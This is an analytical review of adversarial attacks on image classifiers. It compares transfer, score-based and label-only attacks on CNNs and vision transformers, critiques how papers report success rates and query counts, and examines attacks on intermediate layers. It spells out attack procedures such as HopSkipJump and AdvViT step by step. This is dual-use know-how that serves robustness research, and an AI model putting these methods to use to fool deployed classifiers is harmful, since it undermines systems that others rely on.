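However, white-box attacks at this bound succeed almost every time. If one network can be fooled by a change of 1/255 and another only by a change of 5/255, both fail at 8/255 and look equally weak. Testing whether transformers are also harder to fool with white-box attacks would require comparing the smallest successful changes, or repeating the test at bounds low enough for some attacks to fail. The diagonal supports only the conclusion that no architecture protects an undefended network at ε = 0.03.

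### Transfer within and between families

Off the diagonal, the attacker uses gradients from a different network than the one under attack. Attacks still transferred at a substantial rate within a family, so an attacker who has ResNet-34 can often fool ResNet-152. Between families, the results only partly matched Zheng and colleagues' expectation that attacks would transfer better when both networks were convolutional or both were transformers. ConvNeXt was the best source of attacks on ResNet, and both are convolutional, but attacks also transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer.

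ConvNeXt's borrowed design ideas might explain that exception. But attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than the other, which is a larger problem for any explanation based on architectural similarity. In one set of tests on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a plain iterative gradient attack built on VGG-19 fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, while the same attack built on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 only 14.2% of the time. In a second set, the rates were 43.0% and 10.2%. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

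The Bayesian attack removes most of the imbalance by replacing the single surrogate with many variants, whose weights it samples around those of the original. In the first set of tests, it raised the transfer success rate to 90.7% from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 and to 87.6% in the other direction. Much of what looked like a mismatch between architectures apparently came from the plain attack overfitting to one surrogate.

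The choice of surrogate can still determine whether an attack succeeds. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks that combine several surrogates, argues that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they did not examine how this choice affects transfer. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different surrogates and victims, including robust victims.

### Adversarial Divergence

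Zheng and colleagues propose a different predictor of transfer, which they call Adversarial Divergence. For each network, they model the distribution of adversarial changes that work on a given image. They then compare the distributions of two networks using a normalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(δ) · log[P(δ)/Q(δ)],

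where P(δ) is the probability of the change δ for one network and Q(δ) is its probability for the other.

As a toy example, suppose only two patterns of noise exist, and a surrogate's adversarial changes use the first pattern 90% of the time. If a victim's changes use it 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04. If the victim's use it only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 1.76, and attacks built on the surrogate would mostly carry the wrong pattern for that victim. The divergence generally changes when P and Q are swapped, so unlike architectural similarity, it can at least allow for attacks that transfer better in one direction than the other.

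Across the twelve networks, pairs with lower divergence had higher transfer rates. This is useful but not very surprising, because divergence measures whether two networks are vulnerable to the same changes, and a transfer attack succeeds when they are. The measure does not explain why ConvNeXt and Swin share vulnerabilities.

The measure is also hard to use without querying the victim, which is when an attacker would most want it. Estimating the victim's distribution requires adversarial changes that work on the victim, and an attacker who sends no queries has none. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can send queries might use the measure to tune a surrogate until it resembles the victim. An attacker without queries could compute the measure between candidate surrogates and drop near-duplicates to make the group more varied.

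### Architecture or training?

In the transfer experiment, Zheng and colleagues assume that all twelve networks have the same training data distribution and objective. Even if they do, the networks can differ in training length, learning rate and data augmentation, any of which might affect how a network responds to attack.

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the plain gradient attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled ResNeXt-29 37.9% of the time but PyramidNet-272 only 4.9% of the time, although both are undefended convolutional networks. PyramidNet-272's training included automatically chosen image distortions and a method that randomly disturbs its layers. It is also very deep, so its training may not explain the whole difference, but a label such as "convolutional" is clearly a poor guide to how easily a network can be fooled.

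A cleaner test is to vary the training while keeping the architecture fixed. Zheng and colleagues measured transfer among ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. With DI2-FGSM, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B was the best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50. The best surrogate for the ordinary ConvNeXt-B was the ordinary Swin-B, not the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B.

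They traced this to the spatial frequencies, from coarse shading to fine texture, that affect each network's loss. The adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to frequencies that had little effect on the ordinary ones. Since adversarial changes follow the gradient, networks with the same kind of training produce similar noise even when their architectures differ.

The difference between convolutional networks and transformers almost disappears when they are trained the same way, as with the robust ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B that Djilani and colleagues tested. This may not hold for undefended networks, because adversarial training could easily mask a smaller effect of architecture.

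For ordinary training, the best evidence comes from *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, in which Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A lower learning rate, which moves the weights less at each training step, improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. They also cite their earlier work, in which the choice of architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule had only a minimal effect on robustness.

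Changing one training setting can therefore make a network more robust to one kind of black-box attack and less robust to the other, even with the same architecture. A network that looks robust in a query test may simply have been trained with a high learning rate, and may be a poor choice against transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame, however, searched over combinations of settings and found some that improved on existing defences against both.

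### Does smoothness explain the learning-rate effect?

Zimmer and Karame explain their results by the smoothness of the loss, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the image changes. Training at a higher learning rate tends to find flatter solutions, which tend to have a smoother loss around each image. For query attacks, they use an existing result on the size of the smallest successful change δ:

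‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

Here c is how much the loss has to rise, g is the gradient at the original image and σ is the largest curvature. The first term is the distance the attacker would have to move the image if the slope stayed constant. The second term allows for a slope that gets steeper on the way. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the first term is 0.5. A curvature of 0.5 lowers the guaranteed distance to 0.375, and a curvature of 1 lowers it to 0.25.

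This fits the claim that smooth networks resist query attacks, but the formula applies to any attack. If no adversarial image exists within 0.375 of the original, a white-box attacker can't find one there. A smoother network should therefore make white-box attacks harder too, at bounds low enough for the difference to matter. The inequality is no reason to expect a wider gap between white-box and query attackers.

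The argument about transfer is weaker. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers, and state that this limit falls as the victim becomes less smooth. In their formula, though, higher curvature in the victim raises the limit if everything else stays the same. Their conclusion therefore requires a less smooth victim's gradients to align less well with the surrogate's, by enough to outweigh this direct effect. They support this with measurements, so the account may well be right, but the formula doesn't establish it.

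Their account also fits poorly with the comparison between architectures. ResNet-50 has fragmented boundaries in Zheng and colleagues' pictures, and query attacks on it need few queries. If fragmentation means a less smooth loss, ResNet-50 should be hard to attack by transfer. Yet in the six-network test, attacks from all the other networks transferred well to the ordinary ResNet-50. Perhaps the pictures don't show the kind of smoothness that matters, or perhaps the trade-off holds when only the learning rate changes but not across architectures. Either way, smoother boundaries are not yet a good explanation of why attacks on the newer networks need more queries.

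### Query attacks designed for transformers

Transformers may also look robust because the attacks suit other networks. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, designed a decision-based attack around the patches that a transformer uses. Their attack, AdvViT, works as follows:

1. Cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Describe each patch as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, and allow changes only to the nine slowest waves per colour.
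3. Give more weight to patches with a lot of texture, where people are less likely to notice a change.
4. Search for the direction in which the smallest change alters the label, using an existing decision-based attack called Sign-OPT.

For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the second step reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to 5,292. A version called AdvViT+ uses Sign-OPT+, a more efficient successor to Sign-OPT.

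Zhou and colleagues compared AdvViT and AdvViT+ with six earlier attacks on 100 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if it found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 5. DeiT and Swin are transformers, each in three sizes: tiny (T), small (S) and base (B). SurFree, an earlier attack, uses geometry instead of estimating gradients. The last column gives the highest success rate among all eight attacks.

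| Victim model | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT+ | SurFree | AdvViT+ | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 85% | 82% | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 67% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| DeiT-T | 24% | 68% | 68% | 84% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | 11% | 45% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 21% | 46% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Swin-T | 22% | 53% | 47% | 70% | 70% |
| Swin-S | 16% | 34% | 51% | 34% | 51% |
| Swin-B | 18% | 31% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

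Whether DeiT-S appears more robust than ResNet-50 depends on the attack. Sign-OPT succeeds on 11% of images with DeiT-S and 67% with ResNet-50. With SurFree the difference is only ten percentage points, and with AdvViT+ DeiT-S is easier to attack than ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues conclude that transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks, and that earlier studies may have found otherwise because they used attacks designed for convolutional networks.

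That conclusion holds for the smaller transformers. But comparing all the victims under AdvViT+ has the reverse problem, because AdvViT+ does worse than plain Sign-OPT on ResNet-50. An attacker would choose the best attack for each victim. Under those attacks, DeiT-S and Swin-T are about as easy to fool as ResNet-50, while success rates on Swin-S and Swin-B are about 20 points lower. Each rate comes from only 100 images and has a standard error of up to five points, so the first three models are effectively tied, but the 20-point gap is probably real. The larger networks' size or training may explain that gap as much as self-attention does. Attack success on DeiT also falls as the model gets larger, from 84% to 72% to 60%, although the type of network stays the same.

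### Why AdvViT+ works

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to the patches. On DeiT-T, AdvViT+ found changes with an average L2 size of 3.18 with 16-by-16 patches, the same size as the model's own, compared with 3.65 for 8-by-8 patches and 3.70 for 20-by-20. This supports their explanation for DeiT, but the explanation works less well for Swin. The success rate on Swin-T rose from 53% with Sign-OPT+ to 70% with AdvViT+, even though Swin's first layer uses 4-by-4-pixel patches.

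The ablation of AdvViT+ does not show whether its advantage on transformers comes from using patches or from searching fewer dimensions. Without the restriction to low frequencies, the success rate on DeiT-S was 13%. With patches and the restriction but no texture weights, it was 63%, and the full attack reached 72%. The jump from 13% to 63% combines the use of patches with a much smaller search space. It may also include a switch from Sign-OPT to Sign-OPT+, because the results for the unrestricted version are identical to those of an earlier attack built on Sign-OPT. An attack that used Sign-OPT+ to change only low frequencies across the whole image would separate these effects. If it did nearly as well on transformers, the advantage would come mostly from searching fewer dimensions, though that explanation would still have to account for AdvViT+ doing worse than Sign-OPT+ on ResNet-50.

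## How success grows with the number and kind of queries

The success rate of a query attack depends on how many queries it makes. The same attack may fool a classifier on 60% of images with 20,000 queries per image and on nearly all of them with 400,000. How quickly success rises with more queries depends on the perturbation bound, whether the classifier returns scores or only labels, and what other resources the attacker has. White-box attacks at the usual bounds fool undefended classifiers almost every time, so for those classifiers, comparing success rates at different query counts shows how many queries an attacker needs to make up for not having the weights.

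### Score-based attacks on ResNet-50

Zheng and colleagues plotted success rate against the number of queries for untargeted L∞ attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using ImageNet images. Success rates rise fastest and highest for MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack, which all use surrogate models as well as the victim's scores. Among the attacks without surrogates, Square Attack's success rate rises fastest of those that search at random, and SignHunter's of those that estimate gradients. Almost all the methods end with high success rates, though AdvFlow needs a great many queries to get there. On this victim, the choice of attack affects the number of queries needed more than the final success rate.

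Almost every score-based attack succeeds on all images with a perturbation bound of ε = 32/255, but the best success rate at 1/255 is 31%. Zheng and colleagues write that the four attacks with surrogates do better than the others at any bound, but their results at 1/255 show the same 31% for MCG, which uses a surrogate, and Square Attack, which doesn't. A surrogate helps an attacker find adversarial images sooner, but it can't help where none exist within the bound. There is no white-box result at 1/255, so it's unclear how many of the other 69% of images have an adversarial version that close.

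### HopSkipJump: following the boundary with labels

An attacker who sees only labels learns most at the decision boundary, where a faint change can flip the label. HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2020, makes use of this as follows:

1. Start from an image that the victim already misclassifies, such as a photo of something else.
2. Find the boundary on the straight line between that image and the original, by testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes. Ten such queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line's length.
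3. At the boundary, add n faint random patterns u₁, …, uₙ to the image, one at a time. Record φᵢ = 1 if the label is wrong and φᵢ = −1 if it is right.
4. Compute the average (1/n) · Σ φᵢuᵢ. It points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.
5. Step in that direction, using a shorter step if the label turns out to be right.
6. Go back to step 2.

An attacker can get closer to the original image by first stepping away from the boundary. Suppose an image has only two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the victim misclassifies everything above the line y = 3. The attacker has found the boundary at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the original. A step of 2 straight up leads to (4, 5), and the line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (2.4, 3), a distance of 3.84. Another round reduces the distance to 3.33, and the smallest possible distance is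 3.

With real images the estimated direction is much less accurate, but labels are less of a handicap here than one might expect. In 2026, Xu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, worked out the accuracy of a similar estimate, in which each query gives only the sign of the slope along one direction. For n directions at right angles to one another, the expected squared cosine with the true gradient is

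E[cos²] = [1 + (2/π)(n − 1)] / d.

For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels and 100 directions, this gives a cosine of about 0.018. An attacker who could measure each slope exactly would get 0.023, so knowing only the signs lowers the cosine by about a fifth. The distance the attacker has to cover probably adds more queries than this loss does, because HopSkipJump may start from a completely different image, while a score-based attack stays within ε of the original from the beginning.

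Xu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 with 1,000 ImageNet images. In untargeted attacks, the average L2 distance from the original image was 44.5 after 2,000 queries, 26.3 after 4,000 and 11.7 after 10,000. In targeted attacks, it was 33.0 after 10,000 queries and 19.5 after 20,000.

### A success rate needs both a bound and a budget

HopSkipJump has a misclassified image at every stage, so without a bound its success rate is 100% from the first query. Suppose an attack on four images has found misclassified versions at these L2 distances:

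| Image | After 1,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 6 |
| D | 40 | 12 |

For the same attack on the same images, the success rate with ε = 5 is 25% after 1,000 queries and 50% after 10,000. With ε = 10, it is 50% after 1,000 queries and 75% after 10,000.

The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of queries. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted test on Inception-v4, GeoDA, which treats the boundary as locally flat, reached an average distance of 20.1 after 2,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached 48.2. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had a slightly smaller distance, 8.8 compared with 9.7 for GeoDA.

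A query count means little without a limit on how far the adversarial image may be from the original. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) write that SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. But Xu and colleagues found that after 2,000 queries, SurFree's images were still an average distance of 38.5 from the originals, more than twice the limit they set for success. Mahmood and Rathbun warn that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers worked under the same constraints.

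Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem for decision-based attacks by holding success at 100% and plotting the mean squared change per brightness value against the number of queries. This change falls fastest at the start for CISA, which uses a surrogate. It also falls quickly for SignFlip and RayS, but stays high for Sign-OPT even after many queries. However, these are L∞ attacks, and the mean squared change is a poor measure of the largest change. Changing a single value by 0.5 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a mean squared change about 600 times smaller than changing every value by 8/255, yet it exceeds every customary L∞ bound. The curves therefore can't be converted into success rates at a given ε.

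Success can also be measured by how much progress an attack makes. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) introduced the Targeted Edge-Informed Attack (TEA), which starts from a photo of the target class and gradually blends the original image into it. TEA changes the smooth areas of the photo most and largely preserves its edges, because they help keep the target label. When progress stalls, the attacker switches to CGBA-H, an existing attack that follows the decision boundary.

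The study counts an attack as successful if it removes a given percentage of the starting distance. TEA needed 251 queries on average to remove 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest attack, but the resulting images were still far outside a normal bound. On ResNet-50, the median L2 distance was 41.1 after 1,000 queries, over eight times a bound of 5. With CGBA-H continuing from TEA's result, the median fell to 18.3 after 5,000 queries, by which point AHA had caught up at 18.4, and to 4.0 after 20,000. Of these three budgets, only 20,000 queries would have let at least half of the attacks succeed at ε = 5.

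Their comparison with HopSkipJump is hard to trust. On VGG-16, its median distance is exactly 85.219 after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 queries, and on ResNet-50 it falls only from 86.8 to 79.6 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. Xu and colleagues' targeted runs on two other networks came down to 19.5 and 12.8 with the same budget. The networks differ, but a median that doesn't change over 15,000 queries suggests that the attack had stalled, perhaps because of its settings.

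### Guiding the queries with a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient can suggest which directions are worth measuring. Suppose it has a cosine of c with the victim's gradient. The attacker measures the victim's slope along it, and also along n random directions at right angles to it. By the same reasoning that gave the n/d rule, the combined estimate has

E[cos²] = c² + (1 − c²) · n/(d − 1).

A surrogate with c = 0.1 would be poor for a transfer attack, but it can still improve a gradient estimate. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, measuring along the surrogate's gradient and 99 random directions gives an estimate with a cosine of about 0.10, compared with 0.023 for 100 random directions alone. Reaching 0.10 with only random directions would take about 2,000 of them, so most of the estimate's accuracy comes from the single measurement along the surrogate's gradient. If c were only 0.01, that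 measurement would add almost nothing, but it would use up only one measurement. A transfer attack with the same surrogate would follow its gradient without testing whether it was any good.

The attacks that perform best in BlackboxBench use this idea in different ways. PRGF samples random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient. MCG trains a generator of likely perturbations on surrogate models, then adapts it to the image and the victim model. CISA uses surrogate gradients in a decision-based attack and adjusts its sampling and step size as it runs. Zheng and colleagues found that, on ResNet-50, CISA had the highest success rate of the 13 decision-based attacks and used the fewest queries on average, in both targeted and untargeted attacks and under both norms.

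Xu and colleagues directly measured how much surrogates reduce the number of queries by running their decision-based attack without surrogates (ARS-OPT) and with them (PARS-OPT). Both versions use momentum, so each step draws on the direction of earlier ones. One of the models they attacked was CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions. The attacks were untargeted, and the L2 bound was equivalent to changing every brightness value by about 8/255.

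| Surrogate models | Success after 2,000 queries | Success after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| ConViT, a transformer | 43.3% | 69.1% |
| Both | 48.7% | 78.8% |

Attacks succeeded more often with 2,000 queries and a ResNet-50 surrogate than with 10,000 queries and no surrogate. A ConViT surrogate helped more than ResNet-50, possibly because the CLIP model was also a transformer.

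Surrogates helped less in targeted attacks, and their benefit nearly disappeared as the query budget grew. On Inception-v4, two surrogates reduced the average targeted distance from 65.5 to 43.9 after 2,000 queries, but only from 12.7 to 12.3 after 20,000. Restricting ARS-OPT's random directions to a space of 56 by 56 values per colour reduced the distance after 20,000 queries to 7.4 without any surrogates. Adding the two surrogates to that version raised the distance slightly, to 8.3.

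### GreedyPixel and its white-box comparison

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate only to decide which pixels to change first. The attacker ranks the pixels by the size of the surrogate's gradient and works down the list. Each pixel has three colour values, and each can go up or down by ε, which makes eight combinations. The attacker sends all eight to the victim and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

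One GreedyPixel pass over a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 401,408 queries, so a limit of 20,000 queries covers 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image. With that limit and each change capped at ε = 4/255, GreedyPixel succeeded on 84.7% of ImageNet images against VGG-19, 60.0% against ResNet-50 and 37.8% against ViT-B/16. Without a cap on the size of each change, its success rate against ResNet-50 was 99.9%, with an average of 980 queries.

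Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date and say that it is comparable to white-box attacks. Their main ImageNet results show 60.0% for the black-box version on ResNet-50 and 100% for a white-box version, which ranks the pixels by the victim's own gradients. But the white-box version had no query limit, so the two runs differ in budget as well as access. Their supplementary tests make it possible to separate the two:

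| How the attacker ranks the pixels | Query limit | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20,000 | 54.9% |
| By a ConvNeXt surrogate's gradients | 20,000 | 60.0% |
| By the victim's own gradients | 20,000 | 86.1% |
| By a ConvNeXt surrogate's gradients | 400,000 | 99.9% |
| By the victim's own gradients | none | 100.0% |

At the same budget, white-box access raises success by 26 points, and removing the limit accounts for the other 14 points of the original gap. Using the surrogate to choose the order raises success by only about five points over a random order. GreedyPixel matches white-box success on ResNet-50 only when it has enough queries for nearly a full pass over the image. On CIFAR-10, where a full pass takes 8,192 queries, it reached 100% success with a limit of 15,000.

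Even 86.1% is an underestimate of how much access to the weights can help an attacker, because white-box GreedyPixel uses the victim's gradient only to sort the pixels. AutoAttack, which also uses the gradient to choose the changes, succeeded on every image and took 2.6 seconds per image, a ninth of the time white-box GreedyPixel took.

Wang and colleagues also didn't test Square Attack, which needs no surrogate and does best among the random-search attacks in BlackboxBench, so their results don't show that GreedyPixel is the strongest black-box attack. GreedyPixel's clearest advantage is that its changes are hard to see. In a user study of ImageNet images, people couldn't tell 49 of 50 GreedyPixel images from the originals, compared with 38 of 50 for AutoAttack.

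### Giving both attackers the same surrogates

An attack that uses surrogate models often needs fewer queries than one that doesn't, but its search isn't necessarily better. Suya and colleagues tested this on ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates to choose its search directions. It averaged 1,242 queries with 97.7% success, while Square Attack, which used no surrogates, averaged 2,317 queries with 100% success.

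They then combined Square Attack with the same four surrogate models in the simplest way they could. The attacker first builds an adversarial image on the surrogates and submits it, and runs Square Attack only if that image fails. This version succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF needed. If the images that failed to transfer took the usual 2,317 queries each, about 95% of all the images must have succeeded by transfer alone.

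That saving in queries depends on surrogates that resemble the victim. On the robust ImageNet models that Djilani and colleagues attacked, transfer from ordinary surrogates hardly ever worked, so the attacker would have had to run Square Attack on nearly every image.

A related problem with comparing kinds of feedback is that the attacks may not use all the information they receive. In Suya and colleagues' targeted tests with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks using full scores almost always succeeded. They also adapted Square Attack to a model that returns only the top label and its probability. Over most of the range up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack did worse than SignFlip, which ignores the probability. Extra information can't make the best possible attack weaker, so there should be a better way to use that probability.

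### Queries are not the only cost

Suya and colleagues also object that papers count queries but ignore the attacker's computing time. They compared RayS with a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation, using Inception-v3 as the victim. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same computing time, because the Bayesian attack must refit a statistical model that grows with every query. When the victim returned full scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both measures.

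Whether the number of queries or the running time matters more depends on the target. Queries matter more when the target is a paid service with a rate limit, because they are expensive and restricted. Time matters more in a case described by Suya and colleagues, where an encrypted model runs on the attacker's own hardware and the attacker can query it without limit but can't open it. GreedyPixel would suit that attacker better than one would expect from its query count. On ResNet-50 it averaged 13,152 queries against 12,217 for a rival attack, GFCS, but took a tenth of the time because it can send eight queries at once.

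Transfer attacks are limited only by computing time, but papers usually fix the number of gradient steps instead. In Suya and colleagues' targeted tests on DenseNet-201, the momentum attack MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran longer. It did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM with the same number of steps, but better in the same amount of time because each of its steps took about half as long. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, however, Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum methods did best with 10 steps and were worse by 50.

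The attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because the images fool the surrogates almost at once, long before success on the victim levels off. The attacker could find out by sending the victim a few images from different stages of the run.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers report the average number of queries over successful attacks only, so an attack can look more efficient because it fails on the hard images. Suppose two attacks are each tried on 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A fools 60 easy images with 200 queries each and 35 harder ones with 4,000 each, and fails on five. Attack B fools only the 60 easy images, with 500 queries each. The reported average is 1,600 queries for A and 500 for B, even though A fools more images and needs fewer queries on the easy ones.

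| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 60% |
| Average over successes only | 1,600 | 500 |
| Average over all images, failures counted at 10,000 | 2,020 | 4,300 |
| Median over all images | 200 | 500 |

A needs fewer queries than B on every image where B succeeds. But A's average query count, as usually computed, is more than three times B's, because A also succeeds on hard images.

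The same thing can happen to a single attack when the limit changes. Wang and colleagues' averages for GreedyPixel on ResNet-50 appear to count each failure at the full limit. If they covered only successes, the images first fooled between 50,000 and 100,000 queries would have taken about 44,000 on average, which is impossible. Subtracting the failures gives the average that most papers would have reported:

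| Query limit | Success rate | Average as reported | Average over successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 | about 8,600 |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 19,598 | about 15,900 |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 21,816 | about 20,300 |
| 200,000 | 99.6% | 22,617 | about 21,900 |
| 400,000 | 99.9% | 23,003 | about 22,600 |

When only successes are counted, GreedyPixel appears to need 2.6 times as many queries with a limit of 400,000 as with 20,000, though the attack is the same and the lower limit only makes it stop sooner. Counting each failure as using the full limit also makes the result depend on a number the experimenter picked. The median over all images doesn't change with the limit as long as more than half of the attacks succeed, but it ignores the hardest images. A curve of success against queries, like the ones Zheng and colleagues plotted, avoids both problems.

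## Attacking a classifier's own intermediate features

An attacker can target a network's intermediate features, which are the activations between its input and output, instead of its scores or labels. A white-box attacker, who has the victim's weights, can change these activations directly or change pixels to alter them. Targeting activations seems to help this attacker mainly when the output's gradient is misleading. Without the weights, an attacker has to use the activations of a surrogate network, and the benefit seems to come from features that different networks share.

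### Changing the activations directly

If g is the layers up to some point and h is the remaining layers, an experimenter can look for a small change η that makes h(g(x) + η) give a wrong label. The experimenter can use PGD almost unchanged, applying it to the activations instead of the pixels and clipping each activation to within a bound of its original value.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, ran this test at different depths of adversarially trained networks. They attacked the pixels of the test images with PGD and recorded the largest change that each attack caused in any activation of a given layer. They then set the layer's bound in proportion to the average of these changes over the images.

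Kumari and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 47% accuracy when they attacked the input pixels using PGD with ε = 8/255. Accuracy was lower when they attacked the intermediate layers, both on CIFAR-10 and on the other image datasets they tried. It generally fell as they attacked deeper layers, then recovered somewhat in the last few. They conclude that adversarial training protects the input but leaves the inner layers highly vulnerable.

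### Why a bound on activations is hard to interpret

That conclusion depends on how the bounds compare. The same ε can allow a larger relative change at one layer than at another, because layers have different scales. Many networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In these networks, multiplying a layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would not affect any prediction, but a change of 1 in that layer's outputs would then have a tenth of its former effect.

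Kumari and colleagues' bounds adjust for scale, but they still allow changes that a pixel attack can't make. Suppose an adversarial image changes a layer's four activations by 1.0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. A bound set at the largest change, 1.0, lets the experimenter move all four activations by up to 1.0 in either direction. The total L2 change can then reach 2.0, compared with 1.03 for the adversarial image. With thousands of activations, the difference can be much larger.

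Some of the allowed changes produce activations that no image could. Suppose an image has one brightness value, x, and a layer has two activations, x and 2x. An image with x = 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.8). Changing the first activation to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.8), which no value of x can produce. In ResNet-50, the first layer turns 150,528 brightness values into 802,816 activations, so images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible activations. A deeper layer may have fewer activations than the image has brightness values, but producing a given set of them may still require changing pixels by far more than ε.

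A network can therefore be robust as a whole even though its later layers are not. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge this, using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of the constants of its early and later layers. If the early layers shrink every change to a tenth of its size and the later ones magnify it up to fivefold, the output changes by at most half as much as the input. Their measurements are compatible with this explanation. Adversarial training lowered the estimated constant of the whole network but had no consistent effect on that of the later layers.

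### Turning changed activations back into images

Kumari and colleagues also tested how much an attacker can exploit the weakness in the intermediate activations by changing only the image. Their Latent Attack first finds a change to the activations that causes a mistake, then adjusts the image's pixels within the usual bound to bring its activations as close as possible to the changed ones. It repeats these two stages several times. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

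| Data and pixel bound | PGD on the output loss | Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% |

Nearly all of the advantage disappeared once the attacker had to produce an image. The lead of 0.14 points on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the 0.51 points of accuracy that a slightly further trained version of that network lost when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. The Latent Attack worked best on the layers nearest the pixels, although direct changes to the features did more damage deeper in the network. An attacker who controls only the pixels probably could not produce most of the harmful changes in the deeper layers.

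Training a network against those changes still made it more robust. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes a robust network on attacked images and attacked activations together. After two passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 53.04%, compared with 46.19% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training. Adding random noise to the activations instead gave 46.41%, so the direction of the change mattered. The network also did better against transfer attacks and two score-based attacks over a range of perturbation bounds, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might have shown a smaller gain.

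*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) reduces the computation this kind of training needs by taking a single sign step at each chosen layer. Backpropagating to the pixels also computes the gradient at every layer in between, so one pass gives the directions for all the steps.

### Using a feature bound in place of a pixel bound

An attacker can also change the pixels but limit how far the activations move. The attacker records the range of each activation on the training images and lets the activation vary by a fixed percentage of that range. Under a 10% bound, an activation with a range of 0 to 1,000 and a current value of 500 could vary from 400 to 600. The simplest way to enforce the bound is to clip the activations, as PGD clips pixels.

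Clipping keeps pixels within a bound because the attacker sets them directly. Activations are computed from the pixels, so clipping activations during the attack changes the network. Once an activation reaches its bound, the clipped value stays constant and its gradient is zero, but changes to the pixels can still push the unclipped activation past the bound. The finished image then produces an out-of-bounds activation in the original network, which has no clipping.

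The results below are from a test on an adversarially trained ResNet-152, with a bound of 1% of each activation's range. The two-step method alternates between activations and pixels, much like the Latent Attack. The barrier method adds a penalty to the loss as an activation nears its limit.

| Method | Images that stayed within the bound | Average largest change, relative to the bound | Success rate |
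|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0% | 429% | 21.9% |
| Two-step | 0% | 204% | 21.9% |
| Barrier | 97% | 91% | 25.8% |

The barrier penalty is 100,000 · r²⁰⁰, where r is the change in an activation divided by the maximum change allowed. The penalty is about 0.00007 at r = 0.9 and about 13,400 at r = 0.99, so it barely restricts the attack until an activation is close to its limit.

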